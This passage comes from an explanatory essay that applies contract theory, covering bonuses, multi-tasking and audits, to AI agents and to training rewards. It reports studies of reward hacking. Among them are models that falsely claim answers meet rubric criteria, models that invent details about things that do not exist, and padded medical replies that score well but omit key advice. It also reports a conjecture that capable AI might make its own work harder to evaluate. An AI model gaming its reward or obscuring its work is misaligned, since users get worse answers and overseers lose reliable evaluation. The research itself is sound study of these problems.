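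The extra resources raised success on the scheduling tasks from 0.60 to 1.00 under neutral wording. That is only six more tasks, but a result this one-sided would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.032). The paper's abstract gives p = 0.008, but that figure is for the gain under the persuasive wording. The average cost per task rose by a factor of 4.8, assuming the larger model costs four times as much per token.

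Su calculates that extra resources would increase successes per unit of cost only if the basic set-up succeeded less than 1/4.8, or about 21%, of the time. The small model did far better than that even on the scheduling tasks. But a principal who cares about total gain should consider the cost of each additional success, which here equalled that of about 31,000 tokens from the small model. That is about 3 cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, and most people would pay that to have a meeting scheduled correctly. The larger model was unnecessary for the document and planning tasks, which the small one handled perfectly under neutral wording.

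This result does not show that extra resources motivated an AI agent. Su allocated them by the value of each task, not by an agent's record, so they fail Su's own requirement that an incentive depend on verified results. The experiment also changed the model, the token limit, the checking and the number of attempts together, and these changes can improve the work without giving an agent a reason to try harder.

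In the worked example, suppose a better model raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 for careless work and from 0.8 to 1 for careful work. The principal gets better results whatever the agent does. But care still raises the chance of success by 0.3, so the bonus needed to make the agent careful is still 33.3.

Su also simulated 3,000 tasks with a contract that combined bonuses, checks, permissions and a choice of model for each task. The full contract raised the value produced per unit of cost from 7.09 to 16.67. Su wrote the agent's response to incentives into the simulation, so the result cannot show how real models respond. Even so, most of the gain came from matching resources to tasks. Removing that part of the contract cut the ratio by 79%, whereas raising the bonus by half had no detectable effect. Su's theory gives a larger role to a lasting identity, because an AI agent can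 lose later resources only if it continues to exist.

A direct test would give two groups of AI agents the same model and current budget and vary only the terms for later resources. One group would be promised more resources if its work passed a check, and the other would be promised the same resources regardless. If the first group did better on the current work, the promise would have acted as an incentive.

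### What can games show about AI agents at work?

In contract games, language models often make the choices that contract theory recommends. In 2025, Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu had models play both principal and agent, according to Malenfant. The principals could offer incentive, trust or bonus contracts, and the agents chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust-based ones, and more deliberation brought their choices closer to the theory's predictions.

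That is useful for understanding AI agents that negotiate prices or fees for their users, because those tasks have payoffs that can be written down. It is less useful for understanding an agent that reviews 300 supplier contracts, because nobody tells that agent that opening a file costs 0.35 or what share of the benefit it will receive. If it stops after fifty files, the reason may simply be a habit from training.

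A model may also treat points in a game differently from consequences at work. In some of its explanations, Fable dismissed the private gain as synthetic. That is a sensible response to an experiment, but it doesn't show what the model would do if careful work risked missing a real deadline or exceeding a real token limit.

The games show that telling a model that helping will lower its own payoff can discourage it from helping. Sol and Nemotron never helped in the 1,395 decisions where helping would have benefited the team but lowered their own payoff. A company that tells its AI agent to count every token as a loss might therefore get fewer checks and warnings from it, particularly when they would benefit someone else.

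A firm could find out what an AI agent does without such an instruction by giving it versions of the same job that differ only in length and counting how many files it opens in each. If the agent opens all 30 files in a short job but only 50 of 300 in a long one, the firm has found neglect without having to know the model's preferences.

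## What happens when training rewards only the part of the work that can be measured?

An AI agent may stop reading after 50 of 300 contracts because, in training, a tidy list scored well whether or not the agent had read the files. Economists have studied the human version of this problem since around 1990. If a job has several parts and pay depends on only one, the worker has a reason to neglect the rest. In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) calls this multi-tasking.

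Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for test results thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and clear speech, and argued that a fixed wage would be better.

### How a bonus can make the work worse

Suppose an employee has ten hours for two tasks, and the value of the work is the hours spent on the first multiplied by the hours spent on the second. The employer can measure only the hours spent on the first task. The employee is content to work all ten hours and does not mind how they are divided.

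On flat pay, the employee is willing to follow instructions and spends five hours on each task, so the work is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If the employer adds a bonus for the first task, however small, the employee gains by spending all ten hours on it, and the work is worth 10 × 0 = 0. This happens even though the employer measures the first task perfectly and the employee does not dislike risk.

Unlike the agent in the earlier worked example, this employee will do some work without a bonus. Otherwise, flat pay would produce 0 × 0, and weak incentives would have no advantage.

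Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Among contracts that are linear in the measured result, the best one pays no bonus for finishing on time. They suggest that this is why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, while commercial buyers, who can specify and monitor quality, often do.

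In most jobs a small bonus shifts only some of the effort. For a risk-neutral agent who does some of the unmeasured work even without a bonus, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

where

- B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and of unmeasured effort is worth to the principal;
- C₂₂ is how fast the cost of a further unit of unmeasured effort rises as the agent does more of it;
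- C₁₂ is how much a unit of measured effort adds to that cost.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and the ratio is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5 instead of 1. If the unmeasured effort is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the principal would like to penalise measured output. But an agent who can easily hide output would then hide it, so the principal does best to offer no bonus. If doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1.

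A bonus can also go wrong when there is only one task. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally fails to give the best incentives, even if the agent is risk-neutral. The contract's efficiency depends on how the measure is related to the objective.

To illustrate, suppose half of a firm's contracts are complicated and half are simple. The agent can tell which is which, but the firm cannot. Effort e on a contract costs the agent ½e². It is worth 2e to the firm if the contract is complicated and nothing if it is simple. The firm pays a bonus in proportion to a measure of the work:

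| Measured work on a complicated contract | Measured work on a simple contract | Largest joint gain per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2e | 0 | 1 |
| e | e | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2e | 0 |

Effort receives the same credit under all three measures when averaged over the two kinds of contract, and that average is correct. But the measures are not equally useful, because the agent works hardest on contracts where effort receives the most credit.

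### When does the theory advise weak incentives?

The case for weak incentives is strongest when the unmeasured work matters a great deal, competes with the measured work for the same time or attention, and would get done to some extent without a bonus. If the value of the ten hours were the sum of the hours spent on each task instead of their product, a bonus would do no harm, since 10 + 0 is as good as 5 + 5. Prendergast reports the theory's prediction that employers will typically not tie pay to explicit measures in complex jobs.

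Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest changing the job instead of the pay. The employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the others to a second worker on flat pay. Instead of rewarding a neglected task, the employer can also forbid activities that would draw the worker away from it.

Many employers use a supervisor's judgement alongside objective measures when they set bonuses. A court cannot verify that judgement, so the employer may be tempted to deny a bonus that the worker has earned. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) finds that better objective measures can justify putting more weight on subjective ones. Better measures make the employment relationship more valuable, so the employer has more to lose by breaking its promise and is less likely to do so. A developer that trains a model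 does not have this problem, because it has made no promise to the model.

### How is a training reward like pay?

In both cases, behaviour follows what earns the reward. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison, much as a flat fee gives a worker no reason to prefer one action to another. In one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers eventually got full marks on 41.2% of the questions. During training, the model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the marking criteria, even when they left out the derivation the question asked for.

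A bonus changes an employee's behavior because the employee expects it. A training reward comes after the attempt and changes the model whether or not the model expected it. An employee can return to the neglected task as soon as the bonus ends, but a model keeps its learned habits even after its developer stops scoring it. A customer who later uses the model therefore can't undo those habits by changing the payment.

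A training reward also doesn't have to compensate for effort or risk, as a wage does, because the model has no participation constraint, meaning that it can't turn down the work. The main remaining reason to weaken the reward is therefore that it leads the model to neglect unmeasured work.

Developers can't always weaken a training reward by making it smaller. Some training methods rescale the scores within each group of attempts, so halving every score makes no difference. Developers can instead stop training earlier, or add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour (a KL penalty, named after the statistical measure of the difference). The value of 25 under flat pay depended on an employee who would divide the time well when told to. With a model, the result depends instead on its earlier behaviour, which may be poor to begin with.

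### A theory of neglected qualities

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. They treat it as the predictable result of optimising for an incomplete score. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already used the principal-agent framework in 2020 to study rewards that leave things out.

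Their main proposition assumes that

- the work has N qualities that matter, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity;
- the evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N;
- the model's effort responds to the evaluation;
- the total amount of effort is limited.

Quality i has a true weight w_i, and if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight r_i. More effort on a quality always improves it, but each further unit helps less. The model behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

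- λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)·w_i if it does not

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives behaviour instead of the designer's real aims. The proposition states that unscored qualities never get more effort than they should, that they get strictly less whenever every quality would get some effort, and that the work as a whole is worth less than it could be.

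The proof uses the ratio of the weight the model acts on to the true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for an unscored quality and higher for every scored one. If an unscored quality got more effort than it should, every other quality would too, because their ratios are at least as high. The total would then exceed the effort available.

Suppose again that the model has ten hours, now split between two qualities of equal true weight, each equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives the highest total value, 4.47. If only one quality is scored, with a reward weight equal to its true weight, and λ is 0.5, the model spends 8 hours on the scored quality and 2 on the other. The total value falls by 5%, to 4.24. If λ is 0.9, the model spends 9.9 hours on the scored quality and 0.1 on the other, and the loss is 23%. The loss is smaller than in the first ten-hour case because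 the values here are added, so neglecting one quality does not make the other worthless.

Wang and Huang call the ratio of the two weights a distortion index. They point out that developers can often compute how a reward model responds to each quality, whereas employers rarely know this about their own bonus schemes. A developer who can also estimate the true weights could therefore predict, before releasing the model, which qualities will suffer.

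The paper's ranking of neglect holds when the qualities are equally important and equally easy to produce. The paper also claims that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight, but this does not follow. In the example with λ at 0.5, cutting the reward weight from 1 to 0.8 still leaves the scored quality with 7.6 hours instead of 5, because the division of hours depends on its weight relative to the other quality's.

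They also argue that AI agents with more tools will be worse. Each tool adds a quality that needs checking, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities to check and 20 tools give 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

This part is plausible, but Wang and Huang conclude that neglect must then grow without limit, which is inconsistent with their own model. If nothing is scored, every quality has the weight (1 − λ)·w_i, so the weights are in the right proportions and the AI model divides its effort perfectly, as the employee on flat pay did. Scoring only some qualities can do more harm than scoring all or none of them. With many equally important qualities, λ at 0.5 and reward weights equal to true weights, the loss is 5.7% when a third of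 the qualities are scored but 3.5% when only a tenth are.

A single overall score could solve the problem if it steered the model in the right direction, though they reject the idea because one number can steer the model in only one direction. In the first ten-hour case, a bonus based on the product of the hours would lead the employee to choose 5 and 5. The difficulty is finding a score that responds correctly to everything that matters.

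### What would count against the theory?

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They say their framework does not apply if quality has only one dimension, if the evaluation covers everything, or if the model does not respond to evaluation. To test the framework, they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores, which the theory predicts will get worse.

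In Wang and Huang's model, each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. In practice, careful reasoning may improve both a scored and an unscored quality, and they accept that this would reduce the neglect of unscored qualities. An experiment that found little neglect might therefore mean that the same effort improves both kinds of quality, or that λ is close to zero for the AI model tested.

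Making the prediction precise would require measuring λ separately. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation. This would detect an employee who slacks off when nobody is measuring, but a model that learned in training to skip the reading may skip it in both situations. The comparison would then show no gap even though the neglect is severe. A better test would be to train copies of a model on scores that cover different qualities and compare what happens to the qualities each score leaves out.

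Wang and Huang also conjecture that very capable AI systems will start putting effort into making their work harder to evaluate, so greater ability could leave the principal worse off. They give only a partial argument for this.

### What two reward models paid for

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the reward a model gains in training reflects better work. They used small open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The main runs trained Qwen and Llama models using Qwen and Llama reward models. They chose two reward models that agreed equally often (79.8% of the time) with a separate measure of quality, the average score of two larger reward models.

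They put reward and quality on the same scale and calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (rise in quality / rise in reward)

For example, if the reward rises by 2 while quality rises by 1.2, 40% of the reward gain is not backed by quality. Wang and colleagues call this unbacked reward "rent", by analogy with the profits companies make by influencing a regulator. It differs from the agency rent that a human agent earns through hidden action, because nobody receives any money.

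After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in quality. In one run with a Qwen model and a Qwen reward model, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% at the end, because the reward kept rising after quality had levelled off.

The researchers then asked the models ordinary factual questions, and questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist. For these, an honest answer would be that the model could not verify them.

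| Model and training | Unbacked share of reward gain (%) | Factual questions answered correctly (%) | Factual questions left unanswered (%) | Details invented about nonexistent things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen reward model | 41 | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen, trained with Llama reward model | 43 | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | | 35 | 21 | 95 |
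| Llama, trained with Qwen reward model | 61 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama, trained with Llama reward model | 66 | 2 | 98 | 30 |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details than to an admission of uncertainty, and the models trained with it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and the models trained with it typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

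The two models already invented details most of the time before this training, and the Qwen reward model led them to do so nearly every time. The Llama reward model had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, greatly reducing invention. That would be welcome in a contract review, but the Llama model trained with it answered only 2% of ordinary questions correctly.

Training did not make every unscored fault worse. The models often adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and this habit hardly changed in any of the four combinations. Neither reward model scored such answers noticeably higher or lower than others. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition that tasks must compete for effort, because disagreeing with a user takes no effort away from anything the reward models rewarded.

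Quality mostly levelled off and did not collapse, probably because a KL penalty kept the models close to their earlier behaviour. Two automated judges still preferred the Qwen model trained with the Qwen reward model to its earlier version in about two thirds of comparisons. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, quality fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

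The trained models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than leading commercial models. Wang and colleagues did find that three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used more headings, lists and other formatting after training on preferences. Such formatting accounted for much of the unbacked reward under the Qwen reward model. Its increase doesn't show that larger models invent facts to the same extent. The measure of quality is also imperfect, since it matched the automated judges' verdicts in only about 86% of comparisons.

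### Would better measurement solve the problem?

Some evidence supports the view that neglect is just a sign of bad measurement and that the solution is to measure better. When Wang and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, without further training, the average unbacked share fell from 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with those trained on 80,000.

For open-ended work, many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with two different checkers. Three leading models then checked the same criteria. Whenever the trained model gained credit for a criterion it had previously missed, the researchers recorded whether all three rejected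 that credit.

With the weaker checker, GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On medical questions with the weaker checker, larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller one.

Training with a more accurate checker did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the model trained with that checker, but judges who saw only the answers preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and longer-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular points.

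Adding criteria to the reward may not help until the list is nearly complete. Suppose an employee has nine hours for three tasks, and the value of the work is the product of the hours spent on each. With flat pay, the employee spends three hours on each task, and the value is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With equal bonuses for two of the tasks, the employee spends no time on the third, and the value is 0, the same as if only one task were measured. This is an extreme case, but many jobs have some part that nothing else can replace.

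*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with rubrics, its score on a benchmark's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

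The rubric added up points, so the model could make up for missing the important decision by mentioning many easier things. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the changes affected the reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

They then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all of them. This changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has an easy criterion that the model meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it independently meets 20% of the time. If each criterion earns 50 points separately, improving either by 10 percentage points raises the average reward by 5 points. If the model must meet both to earn the 100 points, the same improvement raises the average by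 2 points for the easy criterion and 9 for the hard one. The reward then works more like a bonus based on the product of the hours.

This, together with a condition in each group that withholds credit for failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 and the benchmark score to 35.0. That is a clear improvement over the usual rubric, but the physicians' score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The gap overstates the loss because the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what users needed. A language model, not a physician, judged whether the answers met the physicians' criteria. The harm also depended on the subject. In creative and other writing, judges nearly always preferred the model trained with the usual rubric to the untrained one.

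Simpler remedies did less well. Cutting the medical answers by 42% left the physicians' score where it was, and a stronger KL penalty restored it only when the model stopped learning. This resembles flat pay, which avoids neglect by giving up the extra effort that a bonus could produce. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for length lowered the rate at which judges preferred the trained model from 67% to 60%. Using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61%. (The same team also tried occasional checks against its better measure of quality, which are a form of audit.)

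Restricting the rewarded activity therefore did not bring back the neglected one, contrary to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model might suggest. In their model, restricting one activity frees the employee's time for others, but nothing in these training runs rewarded the AI for using the saved length well. Their suggestion to split the activities into separate jobs may be more useful. In the contract review, one AI agent could extract every price clause, which a program can partly check, and another, trained without a reward for the number of clauses, could judge what each one allows. This would not help with qualities that belong to the same piece of work, such as the accuracy and completeness of a single answer.

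The experiments with rubrics used leading commercial models only as judges, so the results do not show how much such models neglect unscored work. Their developers can use better checkers and far more data, which should reduce errors from weak measurement. But they also ask their models to do longer and more varied work, for which it is harder to write a complete list of criteria. A developer can test for the problem by keeping some criteria out of the training reward, as the medical researchers did. If performance improves on the rewarded criteria but gets worse on the others, more training on the same reward is likely to widen the gap.

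## When is it worth paying to check the work?

Scoring every answer with a reward model or a rubric is cheap but misses some of what matters. A closer check, which economists call an audit, usually costs too much to run on everything, so the principal has to choose how often to audit and how to respond to any careless work an audit reveals. A customer can audit an AI agent's finished work, and a developer can audit its attempts during training.

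### A wage that the agent can lose

In the worked example, care costs the agent 10 and raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the principal pays a flat wage w, audits each task with probability p at a cost of k, and withholds the wage if the audit finds carelessness. The agent is risk-neutral and can't pay fines. Assume for now that the audit is always right.

A careful agent then earns w − 10, and a careless one earns (1 − p)·w on average. The constraints are

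- participation: w ≥ 10
- incentive: p·w ≥ 10

Unlike the flat fee without audits, a higher wage now encourages care, because the agent has more to lose. The principal can get careful work with a high wage and few audits or with a low wage and many. With p at its minimum of 10/w, the average cost is

w + 10k/w

The total cost is lowest at a wage of w = √(10k), where k is the cost of an audit, provided that wage is at least 10. If an audit costs 10 or less, the cheapest plan is to pay a wage of 10 and audit every task. At k = 10 this costs 20, compared with 26.7 for the outcome bonus. At k = 14.4, the wage should be 12 and the audit rate 83%, for a total of 24. Above about k = 17.8, the outcome bonus is cheaper.

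Real audits miss some deficiencies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three yearly audits. The book recommends raising the detection rate instead of hiring more auditors. But inspecting a tenth more controls would help just as much as raising the detection rate by a tenth, so the advice depends on the book's claim that automated checks raise detection at almost no extra cost.

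In the worked example, if an audit catches 80% of carelessness, the incentive constraint becomes 0.8·p·w ≥ 10. Even a principal who audits every task then has to pay 12.5, which leaves the agent a rent of 2.5.

### Auditing after some results and not others

In 1979 Robert Townsend studied a lender who can find out a borrower's income only by paying to verify it, a problem economists call costly state verification. He showed that if the lender can't verify at random, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender verifies income only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Borrowers gain nothing by pretending to be richer than they are, so checking those who pay in full would waste money.

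Random checks can be cheaper still. Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) found that a principal collecting money from people whose wealth it cannot see should audit those who report low wealth more often than those who report high wealth, and give a rebate to those whose reports prove true.

In Townsend's problem the borrower hides information, but when the agent hides its effort, it is less obvious which results the principal should audit. In the worked example, the principal could pay a flat wage of 20 and audit only failures. A careless agent fails half the time and so loses 10 on average, which is just enough to make care worthwhile. A careful agent fails 20% of the time, so at k = 10 the audits cost 2 per task and the plan costs 22 in total.

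The principal could instead pay a bonus for success and audit every success. A careless agent then never collects the bonus, so the bonus only has to cover the cost of care. The bonus is 10/0.8 = 12.5, and average pay is 10. The audits add 8, for a total of 18. This agrees with the earlier result that a principal whose agent has nothing to lose should investigate successes.

Auditing some successes also remains worthwhile when k is well above 17.8. At k = 20, for example, the principal should audit 40% of successes and pay a bonus of 20, which costs 22.4 in total. The outcome bonus without audits is the best plan of this kind only once an audit costs about 56. The threshold of 17.8 therefore applies only when the principal can't combine audits with a bonus.

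### Rare audits and severe penalties

Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people who consider breaking a rule weigh the gain against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. For a risk-neutral offender, the deterrent depends only on the probability multiplied by the severity. Detecting more offences costs money and raising the fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's argument favours harsh punishment and little checking.

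Suppose the agent in the worked example leaves a deposit of 90 and loses both the deposit and its wage of 10 if an audit finds carelessness. The incentive constraint becomes p × 100 ≥ 10, so the principal needs to audit only one task in ten. At k = 10, the total cost falls from 20 to 11.

An agent without money for a deposit could work for a prize. Suppose the principal audits 1% of tasks, pays 1,000 whenever an audit confirms careful work, and pays nothing otherwise. A careful agent earns an average of 10 per task, which covers its cost, and a careless agent earns nothing.

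| Plan at k = 10 | Tasks audited (%) | Average pay | Average cost of audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bonus of 33.3 | 0 | 26.7 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Wage of 20, audit of every failure | 20 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Wage of 10, audit of every task | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bonus of 12.5, audit of every success | 80 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Wage of 10, deposit of 90 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Prize of 1,000 for audited careful work | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

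The prize is so cheap because it leaves the agent no rent. Under a wage with occasional audits, a careless agent keeps its pay for every task that nobody checks, so the wage has to be high enough to outweigh the temptation to be careless. With the prize, the agent earns nothing for unchecked work. By making the prize larger and rarer, the principal can bring the total as close to 10 as it likes.

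An agent that dislikes risk would ask for far more. The agent with savings of 20 from the earlier example would take care for a 1% chance of a prize only if the prize were about 11,000, which would cost the principal 110 on average. If the principal can offer only a prize, it does best to audit about 32% of tasks and pay 38 for each audited task that passes, at a total cost of 15.3.

The prize motivates even a risk-neutral agent only if the agent believes it will be paid. The principal must have 1,000 available, and it can avoid paying by falsely claiming that another task was chosen for audit or that the work was careless. Experience will not quickly persuade the agent that the audits are real, because at an audit rate of 1% it has an even chance of completing 69 tasks without seeing one. Most workers also need steady pay, whether or not they believe in the prize.

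Deposits raise similar problems when audits can be wrong. Suppose 5% of audits of careful work wrongly find carelessness, and an agent found careless loses both its deposit and its wage of 10. With a deposit of 90 and an audit rate of 10%, a careful agent loses 100 once in 200 tasks on average. With a deposit of 990 and an audit rate of 1%, it loses 1,000 once in 2,000 tasks. The average loss is 0.5 per task in both cases, but the second agent may lose the wages of a hundred tasks through one mistaken audit.

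The principal also needs to know that care costs the agent 10. A principal who doesn't know this has to try different audit rates and see how much carelessness each one turns up. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses this problem for a firm that never observes what a deterred agent would have done. In the worst case, the firm's total loss from not knowing the best audit rate grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks no faster than 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

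### Will the principal carry out the audits?

With a wage of 20 and an audit of half the tasks, the agent is always careful, so the audits find no carelessness and the principal saves 10 each time it skips one. But if the agent expects the principal to skip the audits, it has no reason to be careful.

The principal could bind itself, for example by paying an outsider in advance to choose at random which tasks to audit. Otherwise each side has to guess what the other will do. In equilibrium, the agent is careless half the time, so an audit costing 10 saves the wage of 20 half the time and just breaks even. The principal audits half the tasks, which leaves the agent indifferent between care and carelessness. On average the principal keeps 45, less than the 50 it would get from careless work at no pay.

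Agarwal and colleagues build the same problem into the training of language models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. Training rewards both. In the simplest version, the only equilibrium has

- share of good answers = (c − k)/(c + f)
- audit rate = g/L

where

- c is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer;
- k is its cost of making an audit;
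- f is its penalty for challenging a good answer;
- g is what the solver gains from giving a bad answer, such as credit for sounding convincing;
- L is the gap between the solver's reward for a good answer and its score for a bad one that the auditor catches.

Suppose the auditor's reward c and the solver's penalty L are both 4, and k = f = g = 1. The auditor then checks 25% of answers, and 60% of answers are good. Doubling L cuts the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of good answers at 60%, because with a larger penalty, fewer checks are needed to keep good and bad answers equally worthwhile for the solver. Doubling c instead raises the share of good answers to 78%.

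This holds only if the auditor gains nothing from a harsher penalty. In the worked example, the principal keeps what the agent forfeits, so a deposit of 90 also gives the principal more reason to audit. The agent would then be careless only 10% of the time, even if the principal could not commit to an audit rate. However, a principal who profits from finding carelessness has a reason to find it even when the agent was careful.

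Training may not reach the equilibrium, because the solver and the auditor keep adjusting to each other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A program tries eight reward schemes and increasingly uses those that lead to good results by the designer's standard. By that standard, the best result is a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, and the worst is an uncaught error.

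They tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail. With changing rewards, incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses during training. With fixed rewards, the final figure was 59.8% under one scheme and 60.8% under another, only slightly below the 62.2% for a solver trained alone.

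Part of that improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On 400 new programming problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave incorrect programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a solver trained with one of the fixed schemes. But it also solved fewer problems overall than that solver, and it did worse than the original model by the designer's own standard. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run could give quite different figures.

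The timing of audits matters as well as their number. According to *Blindfold* (2026), Joshua Gans and Richard Holden (2026) show that random oversight deters a utility-maximising agent only if the agent can't learn before acting whether an audit will follow. The principal should therefore generally wait until the work is finished before choosing which tasks to check.

### Audits during training

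Training on the lower score from a failed audit changes a model even if the prospect of an audit doesn't deter it. The developer still faces Becker's question of whether to run many audits with small penalties or a few with large ones.

Wang and colleagues compared the two while training a small Qwen model with a Qwen reward model. They audited a random share of answers and scored those with the better measure of quality instead of the reward model. If the reward model had overrated an audited answer by more than a set tolerance, they also imposed a fine in proportion to the excess. They set the size of the fine so that the audit rate times the fine was always 1, which by Becker's reasoning should deter equally at every audit rate. Two automated judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

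| Share of answers audited | Fine per unit of excess | Win rate against earlier model | Unbacked share of reward gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.666 | 41 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 21 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 11 |
| 5% | none | 0.680 | 37 |
| All | none | 0.757 | below 0 |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 0.039 for every tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare audits with large fines halved the unbacked share, but the judges rated the answers barely better. The judges' ratings are the fairer test, because the audits trained the model partly on the measure that defines the unbacked share.

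Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the variance of the training signal. For an answer that exceeds the tolerance by 1, the average fine is 1 in every run, but its standard deviation is about 7 at an audit rate of 2% and only 2 at 20%. The method compares each answer with the average of seven others to the same question. If one of the eight receives a fine of 50, that average falls by about 7 for each of the other answers. All seven then look better by comparison, including any that had the same fault but weren't audited. The most negative training signal was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2% and −7.5 at 20%, so a few answers that happened to be audited dominated the updates at the lower rate.

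At a 2% audit rate, a group of eight answers has an 85% chance of containing no audited answer, compared with 17% at a 20% rate. Training on a group with no audited answers favours whatever the reward model overrates.

Rare, severe penalties are a problem in training because a limited number of answers gives a poor estimate of the average penalty. People may also respond better to frequent mild penalties than to rare severe ones, but for reasons that don't apply to the model, such as dislike of risk or doubt that the penalty will ever come.

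More frequent audits also replace more of the reward model's scores with better ones, which could improve the model without any deterrence. To test this, the researchers audited 5% of answers without fines. The win rate rose by 0.014, compared with 0.043 when they added fines. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the improvement.

That is reasonable at a 5% audit rate, but they did not repeat the test at 20%. If the benefit of better scores grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 0.056 at 20%, more than the whole gain of 0.048. It probably grows more slowly, since scoring every answer with the better measure added only 0.091. Even so, the experiment can't show how much of the advantage of frequent audits comes from fines.

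### Where should a developer aim the audits?

An auditor can also target answers that seem likely to have problems. Wang and colleagues audited answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. The win rate was 0.731, higher than with random audits of 20% of answers. They had set the rule to audit 5% of answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as training went on, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Per audit, the targeted checks were about as effective as random ones.

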